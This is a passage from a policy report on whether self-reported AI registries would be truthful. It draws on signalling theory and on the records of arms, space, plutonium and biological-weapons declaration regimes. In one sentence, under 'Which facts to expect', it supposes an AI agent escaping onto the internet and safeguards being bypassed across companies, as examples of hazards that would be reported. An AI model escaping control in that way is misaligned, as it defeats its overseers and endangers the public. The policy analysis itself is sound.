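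Reports can distinguish finer ranges when the two sides' interests are closer. If the developer wanted the estimate only 5 points too low, its reports could distinguish three ranges. If it wanted the estimate at least 25 points too low, they could not distinguish any.

Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they corrected the proof and confirmed the theorem. People also behave roughly as the theorem predicts. In *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, messages became less informative as the players' preferences diverged.

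However, a registry's readers may not know which way a developer wants to mislead them. The developer may want investors to overrate its model and regulators to underrate it, and both groups can read a public entry.

On some questions the two sides' interests don't overlap at all. A state that is secretly training a military model wants others to believe it isn't, so it files the same "nothing to report" as a state that has no such model. Readers who understand this learn nothing from either report.

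### When silence gives the answer away

Reports are much more informative when the sender can prove what it says. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost. If the seller promises at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this and does best by disclosing the exact number, even if it is a monopolist that will never meet the buyer again.

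Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with many pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman leaves out nothing that matters. Milgrom stated explicitly that this requires a salesman who can conceal data but cannot misreport them, and a buyer who can tell when something is missing and so can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

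The reader of an AI registry can't check whether a developer has left out a model. A developer can prove that it has a model by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has no others. So if an entry omits the developer's strongest model, the form shows no gap that would make the reader suspicious.

Silence is also harder to interpret when the sender may have no clear result to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and withholds bad ones, so the buyer cannot tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Likewise, an empty field for biological tests in a registry could mean that the results were alarming or that the developer never ran the tests.

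Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts, and showed that the salesman may then report only the most favourable ones. Developers would have the same incentive to report only their best results if a registry form had space for three test results of their choice. The buyer in Milgrom's model can allow for this selection because he knows how many facts the salesman started with. A registry should therefore choose the tests itself, or at least require developers to list every test they ran.

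Grossman showed that a warranty can partly substitute for proof when a seller can't prove a product's quality. A buyer can't easily check how well a car was built, but both buyer and seller can see whether it breaks down. If the seller refuses to insure the buyer fully against a breakdown, the buyer infers that the car is bad. The deposit that Kolt and colleagues suggested for AI developers could work similarly if a developer lost it whenever a hidden model was discovered. But unlike a breakdown, which a driver always notices, a hidden training run may never be discovered.

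### How much "none" should reassure a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular company or state has a large undeclared training run. If it has no such run, it always reports "none". If it has one, it reports "none" 90 per cent of the time and otherwise admits to it.

Among 1,000 actors of this kind, 800 have no hidden run and all of them report "none". The other 200 have one, and 180 of those also report "none". That makes 980 reports of "none", of which 180, or about 18 per cent, are false. The reader started at 20 per cent, so the declaration has hardly helped. In general, Bayes' rule gives

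chance of a hidden run after "none" = pf / (pf + 1 − p)

where p is the chance before the report and f is the share of actors with a hidden run who report "none". If they all do, f is 1 and the chance stays at 20 per cent, as it does under pure cheap talk.

If fear of exposure cuts f from 90 to 40 per cent, only 80 of the 200 file a false report, and the chance that a report is false falls to 80 in 880, or about 9 per cent. If outsiders also search and would detect half of all hidden runs, 40 of the 840 reports for which they find nothing are false, and the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

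| What the reader has learned | Chance that this actor has a hidden run | Chance that at least one of ten such actors has one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 89% |
| "None", when 90% of actors with a run would say so | 18% | 87% |
| No report, but outsiders found nothing | 11% | 69% |
| "None" at 90%, and outsiders found nothing | 10% | 66% |
| "None", when 40% of actors with a run would say so | 9% | 61% |
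| "None" at 40%, and outsiders found nothing | 5% | 39% |

Outside monitoring without a registry is almost as reassuring as a declaration backed by real fear of exposure. If lying is easy, adding a declaration to the monitoring lowers the chance of a hidden run by only one percentage point. The right-hand column matters more for tracking the frontier, because a single hidden run may be the most advanced one. Even in the best case, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the ten actors is hiding something.

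These numbers are invented, and the calculation makes several assumptions. It assumes that the reader knows how often actors lie, that the registry does not affect who starts a run, and that the ten actors decide independently whether to hide one. It also assumes that actors never report a run they don't have and that outsiders never raise a false alarm. Finally, it assumes that outsiders detect the runs of lying actors as easily as anyone else's, which is doubtful, because an actor that lies about a run will probably also try to hide it from outsiders. If outsiders detect only a fifth of the runs that actors lie about, the final figure for one actor is about 7 per cent.

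### The cost of an exposed lie

Defenders of declarations can fairly argue that a signed declaration is never quite cheap talk, even if nobody has a right to check it. A government or company that signs a false one takes a risk it could avoid by saying nothing.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this middle ground, where lying hurts the sender and a bigger lie hurts more. The sender may face a penalty after a later check, as with tax audits, have to work to falsify records, or dislike lying. Senders want to seem better than they are, so almost all of them exaggerate. The receiver expects this and discounts their claims, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it is. The receiver can still work out the true values at the lower end, but senders near the top all make the highest claims, so the receiver can't tell them apart. Reports approach the truth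 as lying becomes more harmful to the sender. When that harm shrinks towards zero, claims become extremely inflated and more senders become indistinguishable.

The same reasoning applies in reverse if developers want to seem smaller than they are. Most would understate their compute, readers would adjust upward, and an honest developer would seem to have used more than it did. At the bottom of the scale, developers would report "nothing to declare", and readers couldn't tell their models apart. Heavy penalties would limit this group mostly to small models, which matter little, but with light penalties it could include some very large ones.

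Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the expected penalty. A company profits from lying if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. If it gains $100 million by hiding a model and would lose $500 million if caught, lying is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. A written declaration probably raises both the chance of exposure and the penalty, because a former employee can disprove it with a single document and a prosecutor can treat a false one as fraud.

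The objection is therefore a good one for companies in countries with working courts, but weaker for governments. No court will fine a state for a false entry, and governments with secret weapons programmes have signed false declarations before. Exposure may also come too late to harm the state. In the model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), a state that has successfully armed in secret wants its rival to know, because it can then demand better terms. A state might likewise choose to reveal a hidden AI programme that gave it a decisive advantage.

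More sources of information can make lying harder. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that, under some conditions, when concealing or falsifying information is burdensome, each sender reveals more if the others do. This supports asking both a developer and its cloud provider for chip-hours. But when disclosing information that senders can prove is burdensome, they found that each sender tends to leave disclosure to the others, and the receiver can end up worse off with more senders. A registry that wants several parties to report on the same facts should therefore keep the burden of reporting low.

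### Openness that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman explain why states often refuse to let outsiders check declarations that tell readers little on their own, even when an agreement would leave both sides better off. Monitoring must show that a state is keeping its promise, but it may also reveal information that would help a rival attack or outbuild it.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and another watches it. The watching state offers a reward for restraint and withdraws it if it discovers cheating. A deal is possible without any openness if

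δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm lowers the state's payoff by k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if the deal had collapsed. The left-hand side is what the state risks losing. S is the largest reward the other party can offer, and τ is the chance that the other party detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The factor δ discounts the next period's payoffs.

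Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, and ignore discounting. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the other side must be able to detect at least a third of unfinished attempts. If the chance doubles to 20 per cent, the other side must be able to detect at least seven in eight. The faster a state can turn a secret effort into an advantage, the more closely the other side must monitor it.

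When outside monitoring can't reveal enough to reassure a rival, the state has to open up. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness, along with inspections, because a report may let readers infer things it doesn't mention. For example, a registry entry might list chip-hours, and a rival that knows a developer's total and the amount used for its declared models can work out how much was left for everything else. A deal therefore needs a level of openness high enough to reassure one side and low enough to protect the other, and sometimes no such level exists.

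Coe and Vaynman identify this problem in the run-up to the 2003 Iraq war. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety, because the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials wrongly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would have. Readers of an AI registry could make the same mistake about a state that leaves fields blank to protect unrelated secrets.

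The problem also helps explain which weapons the great powers managed to limit between the world wars. They limited large warships, which took years to build in plain view, but never agreed on aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to military production and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. Outsiders can see a large data centre, much as they could see a battleship under construction. The work inside is harder to check, as it was in aircraft factories, because the same computers can serve a chatbot or a weapons programme. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states may want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Almost all technology has both to some degree.

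States give up much less under a registry than under an arms treaty, since they can declare a training run and continue it. They therefore have less to gain from lying than a state that has promised to stop. But the declaration may help a rival, and the state that files it gets no promise of restraint in return.

Coe and Vaynman suggest several ways to ease the trade-off. Better sensors can reduce the need for openness, and a trusted third party can look at everything and reveal only whether a state has complied. Monitoring can also be limited to a narrower question, as with a sensor that American negotiators devised in the 1980s for a Soviet missile plant, which would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the details of the others. Similarly, a registry's keeper can hold the exact compute figure and publish only a range. This works only if states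 believe that the keeper is impartial and that no spies have infiltrated the registry, which the CIA's conduct in Iraq makes harder to believe.

### Parties that want to comply

All of this assumes that the reporting party knows the truth and may wish to hide it. Scholars often called institutionalists start instead with states that would benefit from cooperating and are willing to. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions help such states by supplying information and making agreements easier to reach and maintain. A state that can see what others are doing has less reason to act on its worst fears about them.

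In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that many violations come from ambiguous rules, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change behavior within a country. AI reports could easily be wrong for similar reasons. Honest developers may count discarded answers differently, and a ministry may report "none" because it doesn't know what a company on its territory is training.

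In the belief example, suppose that 90 per cent of actors with a hidden run report "none", but a third of those reports come from officials who don't know about the run. Threats will do little to correct those reports. Even without inspectors, clear definitions, a list of companies that must file, and technical help might cut the share reporting "none" from 90 to 60 per cent. The chance of a hidden run after a "none" report would then be about 13 per cent, a bigger improvement than the original declaration achieved.

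Ronald Mitchell, in *Sources of Transparency* (1998), distinguished between information about whether an agreement is achieving its purpose and information about whether each member is complying. Honest mistakes in a few entries do limited damage to the first kind, and members have less reason to falsify entries if nobody will use them to accuse anyone. A registry could therefore give a fair picture of how common certain accidents are, even if nobody should rely on it to prove that a particular state has no secret programme. The institutionalist case is strongest for that kind of use and offers little guidance on actors that understand the rules and intend to break them.

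### Which facts to expect

Developers have the most reason to report a hazard truthfully when it is still spreading and threatens them too. If an AI agent has escaped onto the internet, or someone has found a way around safeguards that many companies use, the company that reports it benefits when others act on the report. Rival governments have much the same interest, since neither wants the other's escaped agent in its power grid. Such reports should be informative even if nobody can check them, because the sender and the reader want nearly the same thing.

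The incentives to report past accidents are less straightforward. Every developer would like to read about the others' accidents, but one that reports its own faces lawsuits and loses customers, while its competitors get most of the benefit. If the accident harmed an outsider, the victim may report it anyway, so the developer does better to report it first. A near miss inside a laboratory has no outside victim to report it, so protection from punishment matters even more.

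A government with a lead over its rivals has reason to hide it from them, because announcing it may prompt other states to speed up or try to steal the model. A company with a lead has mixed motives, since it also wants to impress investors and customers. States that have fallen behind may hide that too, as Britain hid its empty stores. Self-reports will therefore understate capability in some cases and overstate it in others, so readers can't correct them by adding a fixed margin.

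States are less likely to report military use truthfully than anything else in the registry. A state gains by hiding such use from its adversaries, and a state that has none cannot easily prove it and would have to expose other secrets to try. Most states would presumably insist on leaving military systems out of the registry. An explicit exemption would be better than a field in which every state writes "none", because readers would know what the registry didn't cover.

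Coe and Vaynman point out that a state will reveal any information that benefits it, with or without an agreement. Developers likewise already publicise their new models and their most flattering test scores. For such facts, a registry can add a common format and a permanent record, but little new information. It can add more on facts whose disclosure would only slightly disadvantage a developer, such as a rough figure for training compute, the name of a cloud provider, or the existence of a model that the company uses only in-house. A modest penalty, or a second party that holds the same records, could be enough to make honesty the safer choice.

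## How many states report to existing registers, and how fully

For more than forty years, governments have been submitting international reports that nobody has a right to check. The best known of these go to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The General Assembly created it in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, hoping to build trust between states and give some warning when one of them was amassing weapons. The Register has no inspectors, and a state that doesn't report faces no penalty.

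By 31 May each year, every UN member should report the major weapons it exported and imported during the previous calendar year. The seven categories are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. Since 2003 states have also been able to report small arms and light weapons, such as rifles and mortars. They may add what their armed forces already hold and what they have bought from domestic factories. The UN publishes the reports.

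A state that traded nothing should file a nil return. It can also file a "rolling" nil return, which stays valid for three years if the state intends no trade in major weapons during that time, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' notice to governments, *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026).

This timetable would be far too slow for AI. A tank delivered in early January need not appear in the Register until almost 17 months later. At the pace Ansari reported, frontier training compute would double nearly three times in that period.

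### Who stopped reporting

The Register received 124 returns in 2001 (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*, 2022) and 41 in 2021, the fewest ever (Wezeman and Wezeman, *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*).

Most of the states that dropped out had nothing to declare. Holtom and colleagues report that nil returns averaged 59 per cent of all returns in 2000–2003 but only 10 per cent for 2020. Given the totals above, nil returns fell from about 73 to about 4, while returns that listed weapons fell from about 51 to about 37, so nil returns account for roughly four-fifths of the decline.

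That is less alarming than the headline figure, but it is still a problem for an AI registry. Most countries have no frontier developer, so most of their returns would be nil, and governments seem to stop sending nil returns first. Readers would then have to guess whether a country with no entry had nothing to report or had failed to report something.

Participation has since recovered, although late returns make it hard to say by how much. In September 2022, *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counted only 40 returns on trade in 2021. In its yearbook for 2024, UNODA reported another fall, from 74 returns in 2023 to 65 in 2024. By February 2026, however, UNODA had raised the 2024 figure to 71 and counted 75 for 2025.

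The table compares early counts with those in Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, a briefing for members of the related Arms Trade Treaty.

| Year in which the trade took place | Returns in an early count | Returns by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 (August 2022) | 65 |
| 2022 | 70 (December 2023) | 79 |
| 2023 | 65 (UN yearbook for 2024) | 72 |
| 2024 | 68 (October 2025) | 76 |
| 2025 | 72 (August 2026) | 72 |

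In recent years, a little over a third of the UN's 193 members have reported, some of them a year or more late.

### Which states are missing

The arms trade is so concentrated that a register can cover most of it with few participants. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which keeps its own database of arms transfers, estimates that five exporters accounted for 75 per cent of the trade in major weapons in 2012–2021, and 20 exporters for 98 per cent. UNODA cites an estimate that the Register covers around 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently.

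That estimate looks too generous for some years. Russia, then the second-largest exporter, filed nothing for 2022. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) includes lists compiled from UN records, which show that by 5 October 2025, four months after the deadline, the Register had no return for 2024 from the United States, Russia or France, all among the world's largest exporters. About seven more returns arrived by the end of the year, and these may include some from the three countries.

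Importers have a worse record. Wezeman and Wezeman found that four of the ten largest importers did not report for 2022. Saudi Arabia had never reported, Egypt had done so once, for 1992, and Qatar three times. Pakistan had reported 22 times, most recently for 2015.

Even returns from regular participants have gaps. The American return for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries. When Wezeman and Wezeman compared it with other public reports, they found at least 17 more: 12 for Qatar, four for South Korea and one for India. The return left out more than a quarter of the aircraft. Since the missing deliveries were already public, carelessness is a more likely explanation than concealment. Comparing the exporter's and importer's declarations would not have caught the deliveries to Qatar, because Qatar filed no return that year.

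Other entries are accurate but too vague to be very useful. China and Russia give only the number of items in each category. Holtom and colleagues note that Russia reported delivering 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 without naming the type, whereas Belarus specified that the four jets it delivered to Serbia were MiG-29s. A neighbour of Vietnam would want to know whether the aircraft were trainers or modern fighters. An AI registry would have the same problem if a state reported "three frontier models" and nothing else.

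The Register also contains little information about weapons that never cross a border. Of the 70 states that reported for 2022, only 12 described their holdings and only four described their purchases from domestic factories. A country with a large arms industry can therefore report faithfully every year while building up an arsenal that appears nowhere in the Register. UNIDIR adds that more states now make foreign designs under licence, and that these weapons don't count as transfers either.

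### Military budgets

Since 1980 the UN has also invited its members to report their military spending each year. Participation was highest for 2001, when 81 states reported, and then fell to between 30 and 46 in the five years before the 2023 round. UNODA counted 63 reports in 2023 and 57 in 2024. A later notice, UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), puts the figure at 58 for 2024 and 66 for 2025, so participation here has recovered too.

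However, most of the largest military spenders are absent. According to Wezeman and Wezeman, four of the five states with the highest military spending in 2022 did not report for that year. The United States last reported for 2015, China had not reported since 2021, Russia had not reported since 2020, and Saudi Arabia had never reported. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) lists 62 participants, which include none of these four states, nor India or Britain.

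Two voluntary registers with similar participation can differ greatly in how much they cover. For example, the count of 66 states includes Andorra and Liechtenstein, which reported spending nothing.

States that report choose how much detail to give. Of the 62 returns received by July 2025, 23 used the detailed form and 23 a simplified one. Seven gave a single figure, eight were nil returns and one used another format. Armenia's return was a single sentence giving its total spending. Australia used the detailed form, which has separate lines for aircraft, missiles, ships and other equipment, but entered all A$14.1 billion of its procurement under "other".

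### Whether a legal duty helps

The Arms Trade Treaty allows a rough test of whether states report more when the law requires it. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2013, and 118 states were parties by August 2026 (Solmirano, 2026, *Status of Participation*). Parties must report their arms trade by 31 May each year, in much the same categories as the Register, with small arms included. Like the Register, the treaty has no inspectors. A party may share its report only with the other parties and the treaty's secretariat, and may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

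Nijs gives these figures for selected years. The second percentage column shows how many reports had arrived by the parties' first annual conference after the deadline.

| Year of trade | Reports due | On time | Filed by first conference | Filed by August 2026 | Share of filed reports withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 49% | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2017 | 89 | 42% | 54% | 75% | 15% |
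| 2020 | 105 | 44% | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2022 | 110 | 35% | 58% | 73% | 33% |
| 2024 | 113 | 44% | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 41% | 61% | 61% | 30% |

The drop from 87 to 61 per cent is partly an effect of timing, since states have had ten years to send in reports for 2015 and only a few months for 2025. Measured at the first conference each time, the rate fell sharply in the first three years and has partly recovered since 2020. The early fall came as membership grew, and many of the newer members did not report. The founding members have been steadier. Of the 53 states that met their reporting duty for 2015, 49 had also done so for 2023 by October 2025, according to Stohl and Bramlett.

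By 5 October 2025, 64 per cent of the states that owed a treaty report for 2024 had filed one, while only 35 per cent of UN members had filed a return with the voluntary Register. The legal duty may not explain all of this gap, because states that join an arms treaty may be more willing to report anyway. The lists in Stohl and Bramlett allow a fairer comparison by separating treaty parties from other states. Of the 114 treaty parties that were UN members, 62 (54 per cent) had also filed with the Register, compared with only six of the 79 UN members outside the treaty (8 per cent).

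Most of the treaty's apparent advantage therefore comes from which states joined it. The treaty received 72 reports from its parties, only ten more than the Register received from almost the same group of states. That gap probably understates the treaty's influence somewhat, because since 2022 parties have been able to tick a box that lets the UN use their treaty report as a Register return. A UN expert group found that a sizeable share of the Register's returns for 2021–2023 had arrived this way. Still, the treaty has never received as many reports for a single year as the voluntary Register did in 2001.

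The treaty produced fewer public reports than the Register, 50 compared with 68, because parties withheld 22 of their 72 reports from the public. Ten states, including China, kept their treaty report private but published a Register return for the same year. Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some of them wanted to avoid disclosing their small-arms exports.

Public reports can also be incomplete. Fifteen of the 50 states that published their reports for 2024 said they had left out sensitive information, and at least five held back details of weapons sent to Ukraine. Poland omitted its donations to Ukraine altogether. This secrecy is understandable during a war, but it affects the transfers that readers of an arms register most want to know about. Britain's omissions are harder to excuse. It was among the ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s, yet it reported no arms imports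 at all for 2015–2021, and its first treaty report on small-arms imports covered 2024.

States also decide whether to accept the duty to report. Russia has stayed outside the treaty, and the United States signed it but later announced that it would not ratify. Asia has a quarter of the world's states but only 9 per cent of the treaty's parties, according to Solmirano. If an AI treaty had a similar pattern of membership, its reporting rate might look high mainly because the states with the most to report had not joined.

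Some states may report only if their reports are kept confidential. In 2023, 51 of the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) reported to the other members on their forces, and 46 reported on their military budgets. The OSCE publishes neither set of reports. Only 36 members reported their arms transfers, which it does publish. This is consistent with the case for a confidential tier in an AI registry, but secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the agreement that covers forces and budgets also provides for inspections.

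### Why honest returns disagree

Exporters and importers often describe different things in their declarations to an arms register, which makes it harder for the register's keeper to compare their accounts of the same shipment.

Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty may report either the transfers they authorised or those that took place. If one country licenses the sale of 1,000 rifles and the buyer receives 400 of them that year, the rules allow the exporter to report 1,000 and the importer 400. Germany warns in its report that its licences set maximum quantities and can run for more than a year. Of the 22 states that publicly reported exports of major weapons in 2024, 12 gave actual transfers, four gave authorised ones, three mixed the two, and three did not say which they had used.

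Other reporting choices make it impossible to match exporters' records with importers'. Stohl and Bramlett found that the Czech Republic left out imports from other EU members, reasoning that the exporters' reports would show them. Denmark and Norway listed "multiple states" as the destination of many small-arms exports. Botswana gave the source of all its imports as "various". Iceland reported how many weapons it had traded but not with whom.

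A mismatch in such data is weak evidence of lying because it can have many innocent explanations. An AI registry could avoid many innocent mismatches by requiring cloud providers and developers to count chip-hours the same way.

### Satellites and plutonium

The register of space objects has much better coverage. The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires states to tell the UN about each object they launch, including basic details of its orbit and its "general function". The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs says states have registered nearly nine in ten satellites and other spacecraft. It probably helps that launches are hard to hide and that the American military publishes a catalogue of most objects in orbit, so a state gains little by not registering one.

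States must register a space object "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline, and some have taken years. They can also describe its function as loosely as they like. Russia often states only that a military satellite is for defence ministry tasks, and the United States has long used one stock phrase for satellites as different as weather and communications craft. Readers learn that a satellite exists, which they could usually find out anyway, but very little about what it does. A registry of large AI data centres might well have the same weaknesses.

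Stocks of civil plutonium are much harder to observe. In 1997 nine states, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, agreed to declare their stocks every year. The IAEA publishes the declarations as INFCIRC/549, but the agreement gives it no right to check them.

China's last published declaration covered the end of 2016, when it reported about 41 kilograms of separated plutonium. It published nothing for 2017 through 2024 and gave no public explanation. Over those years it was building reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, and fast reactors that can produce more of it. Foreign governments worry that both could supply its weapons programme. China reported while its civil stock was small and stopped as the figure was becoming important to others. A frontier developer or its government could do the same with an AI registry, reporting faithfully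 until it had something it preferred not to declare.

The earlier declarations still had some value. Because China had reported for years, other governments could see that it had stopped and ask why.

### Unable or unwilling

Holtom and colleagues summarise several reasons for the arms Register's decline given by the government experts who reviewed it in 2022. Many governments had no staff assigned to collecting the data, and some had several similar reports to write. Others saw little connection between the Register and their security concerns, such as terrorism and organised crime. The UN's office was also too small to follow up with every government.

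Lack of capacity explains some of the failure to report. By October 2025, 23 parties to the Arms Trade Treaty had never filed a required annual report, and 17 of them were least developed countries, small island states or both. But limited capacity doesn't always prevent reporting, since countries in these groups also filed nine of the 50 reports that arrived on time that year.

If capacity is the obstacle, help should raise participation, and it seems to have done so. Register returns rose from 57 to 70 in 2023, after a special UN effort to encourage reporting, and most of the increase came from the Americas, where ten more states reported. The Bahamas and Guyana sent their first treaty reports in 2025, nine years late. In 2026 the Bahamas, Samoa and the Seychelles sent in missed reports from earlier years. The tick-box may also have helped, since it lets states file one report instead of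 two.

Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain why the largest absent states don't report. Saudi Arabia can afford the staff, and Pakistan filed reports for more than twenty years. The United States blamed a missed return in 2022 on staffing problems and made up for it the following year. But it publishes its defence budget in great detail and still doesn't send the UN a summary, which suggests that it is able to report and isn't trying to hide the figures, but may see nothing to gain from sending them.

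That kind of indifference is easy to overlook if we assume that states fail to report only because they can't or because they have something to hide. Each cause needs a different remedy. Training helps a ministry that lacks staff, and a state that wants to hide something needs a reason to fear exposure. A state that sees no benefit in reporting needs something in return, such as access to other members' reports.

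For an AI registry, lack of capacity would matter most for reporting incidents, which can happen anywhere. It would matter much less for registering frontier models, because the few companies that train them and the governments that host them have plenty of qualified staff. Missing model entries would therefore probably be deliberate.

### What the registers achieved

The arms Register has nevertheless made reporting more normal. UNODA counts 175 states that have reported at least once. UNIDIR found that all 20 of the largest exporters in 2012–2021 had published information on their exports through the Register or the Arms Trade Treaty, whereas only a handful published such information thirty years earlier. The Register may not be the only cause, since many of these states also have national laws that require them to report. OSCE members have also used the Register's categories since 1998,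 and the Arms Trade Treaty and a convention among American states later adopted similar ones.

Governments and journalists can also use published returns to ask about specific transfers. In its return for 2007, Ukraine listed tanks, artillery and small arms that it had delivered to Kenya. After pirates seized a ship carrying more Ukrainian weapons to Kenya in 2008, the return became evidence in confidential talks between governments and in a public debate about what Kenya was doing with the weapons. Ukraine's entry named only Kenya, so journalists and arms specialists working with the UN had to establish that at least some of the weapons had gone on to South Sudan.

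## Declarations with and without inspectors in biology, chemistry and nuclear materials

The arms registers have never had inspectors, so they can't show what inspectors would add. Controls on weapons of mass destruction allow a better comparison. Almost every government belongs to both the biological weapons treaty, which relies on declarations, and the chemical weapons treaty, which adds inspections. In the nuclear field, the same agency has worked with weak access rights and later with stronger ones.

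### What states declare about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from developing, making or keeping biological and toxin weapons. It came into force in 1975 and has 189 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, but it has no inspectorate. Sweden criticised this omission during the negotiations, and France at first refused to join because of it, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2016).

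In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year, and they began in 1987. The exchange is a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary or politically binding exchange meant to reduce suspicion between states. Each party should report by 15 April on six subjects: laboratories and biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, publication of research, relevant laws, past weapons or defence programmes, and vaccine factories (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025).

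Participation in the biological declarations is higher than in the UN's arms Register, and it is rising. CBW Events (2025), a British monitoring service, counted 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024. Its *Slow reading* (2025) reports that the 2025 total had reached 117 by early December, a record for the sixth year running. That is 62 per cent of the parties. Saudi Arabia has filed a biological return in at least three of the past five years but has never filed one with the arms Register, so governments evidently decide for each register whether filing is worth the effort.

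In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list doubts about the completeness and accuracy of the returns, a shortage of analysis, and restricted access to many of them. A state can keep its return from the public. The unit that collects the returns was due to grow from three staff to four. The parties last updated the forms in 2011, a year before biologists described how to edit genes with CRISPR, now a standard laboratory tool.

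### What Moscow left out

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then enlarged its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements for lessons about AI, reports that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991. Biopreparat stockpiled anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus and prepared some of its agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. When the annual exchange of declarations began in 1987, the Soviet Union took part but left out the weapons work.

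In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory but couldn't prove it from outside the country. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues were able to visit the city and interview the victims' families. In 1994 they published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. This is a discouraging precedent for an incident registry, because the false explanation lasted more than a decade even though dozens of people had died in a large city and foreign governments knew about the outbreak.

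Defectors revealed the larger secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and the British and American governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what he told them. In January 1991 the Soviet government let British and American experts into four Biopreparat sites. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, recounted after defecting to the United States in 1992 that the hosts had cleaned the equipment and prepared their answers. The visitors still saw enough to convince them that the programme was offensive, but their hosts went on denying it.

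Russia admitted the biological weapons programme in September 1992. The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* quotes a deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, saying that banned activities had continued "from 1946 until March 1992". Russia had also filed a declaration with the UN, according to a joint statement with Britain and the United States published by FAS, an American scientists' organisation. The 1946 date reflects the declaration form, which covers past work only from 1 January 1946. The programme began in 1928, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

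By then the British and US governments already knew what Russia was declaring, and the declaration was still incomplete. The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's declarations do not document what happened to the weapons programme's materials.

The 1992 agreement was supposed to settle such questions through visits. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that visitors to non-military sites would have unlimited access and could take samples, interview staff and make recordings. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up working groups. British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a ministerial answer recorded by the UK Parliament. They never gained access to the military sites, and the process ended. Russia says it has no biological weapons, but Western officials still have doubts, according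 to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

The lack of inspectors also hurts honest states, which can't clear themselves of false accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. The United States denied it, and only Russia and China voted for the request. Inspectors with a standing right of access might have been able to refute the accusation, but without them anyone inclined to believe it still can.

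### What inspectors confirmed in chemistry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 members to declare any chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors to check these declarations on site.

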